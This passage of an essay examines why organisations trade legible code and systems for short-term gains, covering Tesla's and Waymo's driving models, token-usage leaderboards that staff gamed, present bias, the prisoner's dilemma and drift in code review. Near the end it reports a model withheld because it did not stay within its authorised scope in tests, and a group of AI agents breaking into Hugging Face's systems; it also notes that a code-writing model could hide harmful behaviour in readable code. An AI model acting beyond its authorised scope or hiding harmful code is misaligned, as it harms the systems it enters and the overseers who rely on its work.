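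Revenue was probably part of the motive. Teslarati reported that Musk called end-to-end networks "the right solution for scalable autonomy" while announcing a lower subscription price of $99 a month. But Tesla had been promising self-driving cars for years, and Electrek saw the new version as Tesla's last chance to deliver it on existing hardware. If hand-written rules couldn't do the job, giving them up was easier to justify than giving up a program that worked.

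Public figures don't show how much the change improved the driving. Electrek had heard that version 12 was smoother in some situations and worse in others. Fortune cites drivers' reports that a later version went 40 miles in the city between critical interventions, up from 21, but the version before it already used a network for city driving.

### Waymo keeps parts it can check

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). It has moved from many specialised models to fewer, larger ones, but it doesn't use a single network for everything. Its vice-president Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

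Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the alternative. The company trains its model as a whole, as Tesla does, but the model also produces structured descriptions of the car's surroundings, such as other vehicles and the road layout. A separate part of the system then checks the model's planned path. If the model planned to drive through a parked van, that check could reject the path even if nobody knew why the model had chosen it.

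This is much less than a readable driving program, since a network still makes the decisions, but it shows that companies in the same business can keep their systems legible to different degrees. Waymo's cars have no driver to correct mistakes, while Tesla sold version 12 as a system for drivers to supervise, which may explain why Waymo is willing to pay for more checks. Axios points out that Waymo also has a commercial reason to favour strict safety standards, because its long head start makes them easier to meet than they are for newer rivals.

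### Which programs might follow

Nobody can write down a complete set of rules for judging a chess position well or driving well through a busy street, but the rule for the shop's tax refund already exists and takes a sentence or two to state.

The shop could still abandon the refund program and have a language model work out each refund. Suppose the model reads 1,000 tokens about each return and writes 100. At the prices given earlier for Claude Fable 5.1, each calculation would cost 1.5 cents. With 1,000 returns a day, the shop would pay about $5,500 a year for work that ordinary code does for almost nothing, so even a manager who cared only about this quarter's costs would keep the code. The code also gives the same answer every time, and an accountant can check its steps.

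The shop would probably use a model from the start to decide whether a customer's photo shows a damaged shirt, so it would have no readable program to give up.

The claim is most plausible for tasks in between, such as detecting fraudulent returns. A shop might begin with simple rules, such as flagging anyone who returns more than five items in a month. If a neural network caught more fraud with fewer false alarms, the shop would have a measurable reason to switch, even though its staff could no longer tell an honest customer exactly why the system had flagged them.

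### Programs written in a form people can't read

Chess and Go have inspired another forecast, in which AI still writes programs but people can no longer follow them. Programs for these games first learned from human play. After training on millions of games against themselves, they made moves that even grandmasters struggle to explain. Some computer scientists expect the same with code. They think models write readable code today because they learned from code that people wrote, and will stop doing so as developers train them for results. Engineers would then have to study programs by observing how they behave, much as scientists study nature.

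OpenAI's experiment with school mathematics makes it plausible that source code could be given up, since a model rewarded only for right answers produced solutions that were hard to read. But while a program can play a game against itself without a human judge because the rules decide who won, refund code has to be judged by somebody who knows what the shop owes its customers. Recent coding models also don't all show the predicted drift toward less readable code. OpenAI's models produced cleaner program structures from GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5 while passing more tests.

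The essay *When AI Stops Writing Code for Humans* predicts four phases. In the first, AI writes readable code that people sometimes review. In the second, the code is still readable but nobody reads it. In the third, AI writes in an intermediate language between source code and the processor's instructions, and in the fourth it writes those instructions directly. The essay predicts that programs will become faster and smaller and use less energy, and that the change will take years rather than decades. It acknowledges that people would lose the ability to review or debug the code in the usual way, and that industries that require audits would need new methods.

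The pressure to save reviewers' time is strongest in the move from the first phase to the second. Once nobody reads the code, making it unreadable saves no reading time, so the later phases must bring faster programs or lower computing costs to be worthwhile. That will be difficult, because compilers already turn readable code into fast instructions, and the essay acknowledges that hand-written machine code rarely matches their output. A team that needs a faster program can have an agent write it in Rust instead of Python and still have source code.

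Machine code could also raise the cost of using AI. One line of Python may correspond to dozens of processor instructions, and a model would have to write and later read them all. According to the essay, languages that need fewer tokens should do well during the transition, but the same reasoning counts against machine code.

A new language designed for models might use fewer tokens than Python. Slashdot's *Will AI Force Source Code to Evolve* describes experiments with languages meant to save tokens without regard for human readers. Andrea Griffiths, who works with developers at GitHub, had seen attempts at such languages but no meaningful adoption. Stephen Cass, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, has asked whether AI could skip today's programming languages and produce intermediate code. He would still want programs divided into parts that people can test, and he doesn't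 expect the change soon.

A Slashdot reader asked where the training examples would come from, since models learned to program from human code. The essay has a reasonable answer: developers could compile existing open-source programs and train models on each program's source code together with its compiled version. They could then reward a model when the instructions it writes run correctly. This might teach a model to write machine code, but it wouldn't give customers a reason to want that code.

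Giving up names would be a problem for models as well as people. An agent that sees `was_taxed` in the refund function can guess what the value means. After compilation, the same value may be an unlabelled place in memory, and an agent asked to change the tax rules would have to work out what it represents. Developers could store notes explaining each part alongside the program, but a program with names and explanations attached is already close to source code.

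Agents could also accumulate technical debt in a language of their own, because some arrangements of code would probably be harder to change than others, even for a model. Many of the practices programmers use to avoid such debt, like keeping functions short, reflect the limits of human memory, so agents might have to learn different lessons from their own failures. They might learn quickly, but if they got stuck, people would have no readable program to work from.

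Even a small risk that AI agents will fail to repair a system could outweigh the savings from giving up its source code. Suppose dropping the source saves a shop 10 hours, but people would need 500 hours to rebuild its refund system if the agents couldn't repair it. A 2% chance of failure would cancel the saving. Source code takes almost no storage, so a company that has stopped reading its code still has little reason to delete it.

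### Turning networks back into readable code

Language models could also make AI systems more legible by writing ordinary code to do what neural networks do now. Some AI safety researchers have proposed this approach, which they call constructability. Its goal, like that of Leahy and Alfour's roadmap, is to build AI from parts that people can understand.

A language model would start with a simple program and improve it one pull request at a time. Before anyone used the program, people and automatic reviewers would check the code, and tests and simulations would show how it behaved. Where ordinary code wasn't good enough, the program could use small neural networks, each with one narrow task.

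Some encouraging evidence suggests that better performance does not always require longer code. The chess engine Stockfish gained more than 700 Elo points before it adopted a neural network, while its code stayed about the same length. Language models have also written short programs for scoring a robot's behaviour during training, and some of these worked better than those written by human experts.

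The researchers built a small prototype that recognises one kind of flower in photographs. They trained one network to find petals and another to find the disc at the centre of the flower, then used both to train a detector for whole flower heads, which was about 85% accurate. The full prototype correctly judged whether a photo showed the flower 76% of the time, compared with 92% for an ordinary neural network and 50% for guessing, since half the test photos showed the flower. The exact gap between the prototype and the ordinary network is uncertain because the researchers have also reported 79% for the prototype, and their descriptions of the networks' sizes don't agree.

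The prototype made 24 mistakes per 100 photos, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. It was also only partly legible, because a person could see that it looked for petals and a disc but not how it recognised a petal.

Even a far-sighted company could prefer the ordinary network to the more legible system. It might accept one or two extra mistakes per hundred in return for a system its engineers could correct, but 16 would be too many for most uses. A law could require the more legible system anyway, but its users would then face the extra mistakes.

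The prototype was an early experiment with a few small networks, and coding models have improved a lot since 2024, so the gap may be much smaller now. Stockfish is a more demanding test, because its developers thought their hand-written evaluation was probably the best of its kind, and a network still beat it immediately. If today's agents could write a readable evaluation that closed the 250-point gap, the project's public testing system could confirm it.

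Even if this worked, the size of the code could be a problem. If replacing a large network took 100 million lines of code, about as many as the researchers attribute to Apple's macOS, one person reading 400 lines an hour would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. The model writing the code might also be untrustworthy. Programmers have held contests to hide harmful behaviour in code that looks innocent, so reviewers could still miss it in code that is easy to read.

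## Why short-term numbers are hard to resist

Stockfish's volunteers gave up code they could read for a stronger program, and they thought the trade was fair. The fourth premise is about people who think such a trade is bad and make it anyway. Economists, philosophers and sociologists have explained this in several ways, which call for different remedies. Sometimes people see the long-term drawbacks and still have good reasons to accept them, and sometimes the people who decide don't see the drawbacks at all.

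### Work that nobody counts

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs in which the employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, has a reason to neglect whatever the test doesn't cover.

Suppose an engineer has ten hours to divide between features, which her company counts, and clarity, which it doesn't. She earns a reward of *r* for each hour she puts into features. She also cares about clear code, but each extra hour on clarity matters less to her than the one before. With invented numbers, her satisfaction might be

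*r* × *f* + 8*c* − *c*²/2

where *f* is the hours she spends on features, *c* is the hours she spends on clarity, and the two add up to ten. Moving a little more time to clarity gains her 8 − *c* per hour and costs her *r*, so she stops when *c* = 8 − *r*. With a reward of 3, she spends five hours on each. If the company raises the reward to 7, she spends nine hours on features and one on clarity.

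Suppose the product's long-term value is *f* × *c*, because neither features nor clear code is worth much without the other. The higher reward cuts that value from 25 to 9, while the hours spent on features rise by 80%. The manager's dashboard shows only the increase. The engineer isn't lazy or short-sighted, and she would probably say that clarity matters if asked.

Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is to weaken the reward for the measurable task, sometimes by paying a fixed salary, or to give that task and the harder-to-measure ones to different people. The customer-support firm did the opposite when it set out to double its merged pull requests, though researchers couldn't show that this target caused the loss of review.

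The same conflict can arise between a team and its employer. *The Harness Effect* (2026) considers teams that spend ever more tokens on each small gain in quality. It calls this rational for a team judged on benchmark quality but costly for the organisation that pays for the tokens.

### When staff chase the number itself

The feature count in that example is at least accurate, but a measure can lose its meaning once people know that someone is watching it. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed when writing about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

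Several large companies showed this in 2026 with token use. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began tracking their tokens on internal leaderboards. The Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* quotes employees as saying that colleagues were giving agents needless work to raise their counts. Amazon had told staff that the figures would not affect their performance evaluations, but several believed managers were looking anyway. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough.

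A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026). The Information reported that the company used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, calculates that this would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though Meta presumably pays much less.

Engineers also told Gergely how they inflate their AI usage figures. One at Microsoft asks an agent questions that the documentation already answers, and has it build prototypes just to throw them away. Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend, at one point $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Some engineers there looked up what their colleagues were spending and aimed slightly above the average.

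These anecdotes don't show how much of the total was waste. One engineer at Meta suspected that the company really wanted records of people working with AI, which it could use to train its next coding model, in which case the leaderboard may have worked as intended.

But token use was a poor measure of output even at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools that had set no token target. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers there for five weeks. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users consumed 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users. Engineers used some of those tokens for research and planning, which don't always lead to a commit.

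A simulation suggests that spending more on tokens is sometimes worthwhile. In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models played employees supervising a coding agent. Some had instructions to keep the agent working, and others to get a correct result cheaply. Both groups solved about 48% of the problems taken from real software projects, but the first used more than twice as many tokens. On the hardest problems, however, the first group solved 40% and the second 25%. Because the employees were models following instructions, the experiment is weak evidence of how people respond to a leaderboard.

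Companies pay for the tokens they use, so these employees were costing their employers money by pushing up the number. That supports the first premise, that organisations are guided by numbers, but it doesn't fit the idea that they always choose revenue.

The companies also corrected themselves quickly. Meta's leaderboard disappeared within days of the first report. Amazon shut its KiroRank leaderboard on 29 May, according to Fortune (2026), less than three weeks after the Financial Times story. Amazon officially said the leaderboard had achieved its purpose, but The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that senior vice-president Dave Treadwell acknowledged the extra costs and told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." A bad target for merged code could survive much longer, because companies are billed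 for wasted tokens but not for code that their engineers no longer understand.

### Ten hours now or sixteen later

In the earlier break-even example, a shop could save 10 hours now by merging a hard-to-read refund system but lose 16 hours on later changes. Some people would make that choice because of present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to the present. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin analysed this bias in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999).

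Suppose the shop's manager gives every later hour half the weight of an hour today. In January she plans a release for March. The 10 hours of tidying and the 16 hours of extra work are both in the future, so she weighs 5 against 8 and decides to have the code tidied. In March, the 10 hours count in full and the 16 still count as 8, so she merges the messy code, even though only the date has changed. She would have kept to her plan if she had given later hours more than 62.5% of the weight of present ones.

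A manager who knows she is prone to present bias can commit herself in advance, for instance by setting the system in January to reject overlong functions. In Atlassian's survey, most practitioners called readability crucial and named lack of time as the biggest obstacle to it. Present bias could explain that answer, but so could a real lack of time.

Relying heavily on agents doesn't prove that a team is short-sighted, because a sound bet on better models can produce the same behaviour. Under the break-even rule, a manager who expects agents to make most later changes can be right to merge the messy code. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulated mixed teams of people and agents and found that spending more than half of developer costs on tokens can be the best choice when agents are capable, work moves fast and bugs cost little. When bugs are expensive or agents are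 weak, the best teams often spend less than half.

The timing of the decision would help show whether a manager is betting on better models or giving in to short-term numbers. If she is betting, she should make the same choice in January as in March and accept a rule that commits her to it. She should also be stricter with payment code than with a throwaway script, because losing the bet would do more harm there. She can check the result by counting the later changes that people have to make. With eight later changes at two extra hours each, the bet succeeds if people have to make fewer than five of them. A company that never counts these changes may still be right, but it isn't treating its choice as a bet.

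### What investors punish

A manager with no present bias may still put this quarter first because investors do. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed financial executives at 401 firms, and 78% said they would give up economic value for smooth earnings. Their 2004 working paper adds that 55% would avoid starting a very profitable project if it meant missing analysts' forecasts for the quarter.

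The executives had reason to fear missing an earnings target. Investors assume that most companies can find an extra cent or two of earnings per share when they need it, so they see even a small miss as a sign of hidden trouble, and the share price can fall sharply. Most of the executives thought they were choosing the lesser evil. Graham and colleagues accept that this might be the best choice for each of them, given how the market reacts.

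A software company could face the same choice. Suppose it is $1 million short of its forecast with two weeks left in the quarter. A customer will pay $2 million on delivery of a feature that already works, but the company's engineers want three weeks to make the code readable. If the company delivers now, it meets its forecast, and the engineers can tidy the code next quarter unless the company is short of its forecast again.

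The survey doesn't show how often this happens. Only about 10% of the executives invited to take part responded, around 2003, and they described what they would do rather than what they had done. None of the questions were about code. Investors in AI companies may also care more about growth than about smooth earnings, though that could increase the pressure to ship. However, the Financial Times links the push for AI use inside Silicon Valley companies to their need to show a return on enormous spending on data centres.

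### Two firms that both prefer readable code

Rivals can have the same effect as investors. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game now known as the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and it applies to two firms that sell competing software.

Suppose two competing firms each earn $10 million a year while both keep their code legible. If only one drops legibility, it releases features sooner and takes $4 million in profit from its rival, but its messy code costs it $2 million. If both drop it, neither gains customers and each still loses $2 million to messy code. Their profits, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

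| | B keeps legibility | B drops legibility |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps legibility** | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 12 |
| **A drops legibility** | A 12, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

Both firms would rather earn 10 each by keeping their code legible than 8 each by dropping legibility. But if B keeps its code legible, A earns 12 by dropping legibility and 10 by keeping it. If B drops legibility, A earns 8 by dropping it too and 6 by keeping it. A therefore earns more by dropping legibility whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both drop it and earn 8. Both can understand this and still be unable to avoid it by themselves.

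The result depends on the numbers. If messy code cost a firm $5 million a year instead of $2 million, neither firm would drop legibility. A fine of more than $2 million for dropping it would also deter both firms, provided an inspector could tell which one had broken the rule. Firms that compete for many years can sometimes cooperate without a rule, because each can retaliate if the other stops cooperating. That is harder here because neither firm can see the other's source code.

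Competitors don't always all give up legibility. Waymo kept separate checks on its driving model after Tesla had moved to a single network, and OpenAI's models wrote better-structured programs while the company competed on test scores. In these cases, giving up legibility may have had smaller advantages or greater drawbacks than the claim implies.

### When the number replaces the aim

In all these cases, people know they are giving something up, but in *Value Capture* (2024) the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a process in which they forget. Value capture happens when people whose values are rich and hard to state enter a setting that offers a simpler version, usually a number, and that version takes over their reasoning. For example, someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring about steps even when their knees hurt.

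Numbers are attractive partly because people can compare them without having to interpret them. The number of pull requests an engineer merged is a single figure, while explaining whether another engineer can build on her code takes a long answer from someone who knows the code. An engineer who joins a company that discusses only the number of merges may come to think that good engineers are those who merge the most. Telling her to resist the pressure would then be useless, because she wouldn't feel any conflict.

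The Microsoft engineer who asks needless questions is not a case of value capture, because he or she knows that the tokens are wasted. It is harder to tell whether the people who compete to be a "Token Legend", or their managers, are. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times more productive as a result. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him telling Forbes, "Keep doing it. No limit." That may be a good judgement about one engineer, but it would become value capture if the company started to treat high spending as the achievement.

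Shopify found a way to limit the influence of its token counts. It had celebrated its heaviest token users since 2025, but its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, also asked them what they were building. The company later renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that people would stop competing. A company that counts pull requests could similarly have a senior engineer go through a few of them with whoever merges the most.

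### Feeling faster than you are

People can also overestimate the gain they are chasing. In a trial METR published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result is out of date, because the developers were using tools from early 2025. METR began a second trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial now appeared to work faster with AI, although the range of uncertainty included no change. It also warned that the figures were unreliable, because many developers kept tasks out of the trial that they no longer wanted to do without AI. In a METR survey a few months later, engineers estimated that AI roughly doubled the value of their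 work. They may be right, but developers in the 2025 trial also estimated their own gains from AI and were wrong.

Such estimates can leave out the time that one engineer's use of AI takes from colleagues. In the survey at JetBrains, technical staff who used coding agents reported saving a median of 10 hours in the past week, but the question covered only the time that their own tool had saved or lost them. Elsewhere in the survey, 55% of those who answered said they had dealt with colleagues' work that they suspected AI had produced, and the average loss was 1.6 hours a week.

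A wrong estimate can change the result of the break-even rule. If the shop expects to lose 8 hours later and believes it is saving 10 now, it will skip legibility. If it is really saving only 6, it loses 2 hours overall, and its manager will still think the decision was a good one.

### How skipping becomes normal

A team can also stop reading AI-written code without anyone deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this kind of drift in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Each time, engineers and managers examined the damage, concluded that the risk was acceptable and flew again, so the next case of damage looked less alarming. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that pressure to launch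 mattered because it shaped what everybody came to regard as normal, and rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to their schedule.

Code review could decay in the same way. Suppose one unread change in 500 causes a serious failure. A team that merges 50 changes without reading them has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. It will be tempted to conclude that it didn't need to read them, and to let more changes skip review. Even after 500 unread changes, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is still 37%.

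Engineers at Meta told Gergely that careless AI-generated code seemed to have caused some of the company's serious incidents. Whether drift continues depends on how a company responds to such incidents. If it repairs the fault and carries on as before, the next incident will seem more ordinary. But drift can also reverse, as it did in the GitHub projects that returned to reviewing agents' work.

### Executives who don't see what engineers see

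The fourth premise depends on the same people seeing the cost and making the decision, but in many companies they are different people. The report from the consultancy Thoughtworks' 2026 retreat on the future of software development concluded that the gap between executives' and engineers' expectations is a bigger risk than any technical limitation. Fowler, who works there, summarised the findings in July.

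Engineers at the retreat worried that boards were looking at promised productivity gains and giving too little thought to risks, especially security. Fowler suggests that many managers find language models good at writing and summarising management reports, and so assume they are equally good at programming. He also thinks that boards get excited by cost-cutting, and that this drives much of the adoption.

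Engineers deal with problems that the board never hears about. One team spent three days trying to find out who had asked for a feature that an agent had added unprompted. Participants also described a company that saved $50 million by letting a model decide how often to replace air filters. The model was trained on data from equipment in the desert, but the company's equipment was in the Arctic, where the filters clogged with dead mosquitoes and caught fire. The company reportedly lost $100 billion, but that figure is hard to believe, and Fowler doesn't name the company.

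This is the engineers' view, and Thoughtworks sells advice on the problems it describes. Engineers can also be wrong about what the business needs. But if the gap is real, some companies are giving up readable code because their leaders don't know it is happening. That is easier to fix than a prisoner's dilemma. Some engineers have shown board members how an attacker could break into their systems, and Fowler suggests involving the legal department, whose staff have seen language models do poor work.

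### A release that OpenAI held back

Companies can resist commercial pressure even when a lot of money is at stake. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In September it shelved the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal.

Several things probably made it easier for OpenAI to hold back the next version. Tests had produced a clear result before the release, so managers had more than a vague worry to act on. OpenAI had also seen what could go wrong in July, when a large group of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September outside investigators had published their findings and a US senator had opened an inquiry. OpenAI also still had a product to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun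 to release earlier that month. These are inferences from the timing, and OpenAI may still release the model later.

Amazon's 90-day reset was similar in some ways, since it followed outages in which the company lost orders within hours. In both cases the danger was visible and someone senior had the power to stop.

Illegible code rarely gives managers such a clear reason to stop. OpenAI held back a model because of what it did. A model that behaved well would have passed the same tests even if nobody had read the software used to train it. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which could give managers a failed test to act on in such a case.
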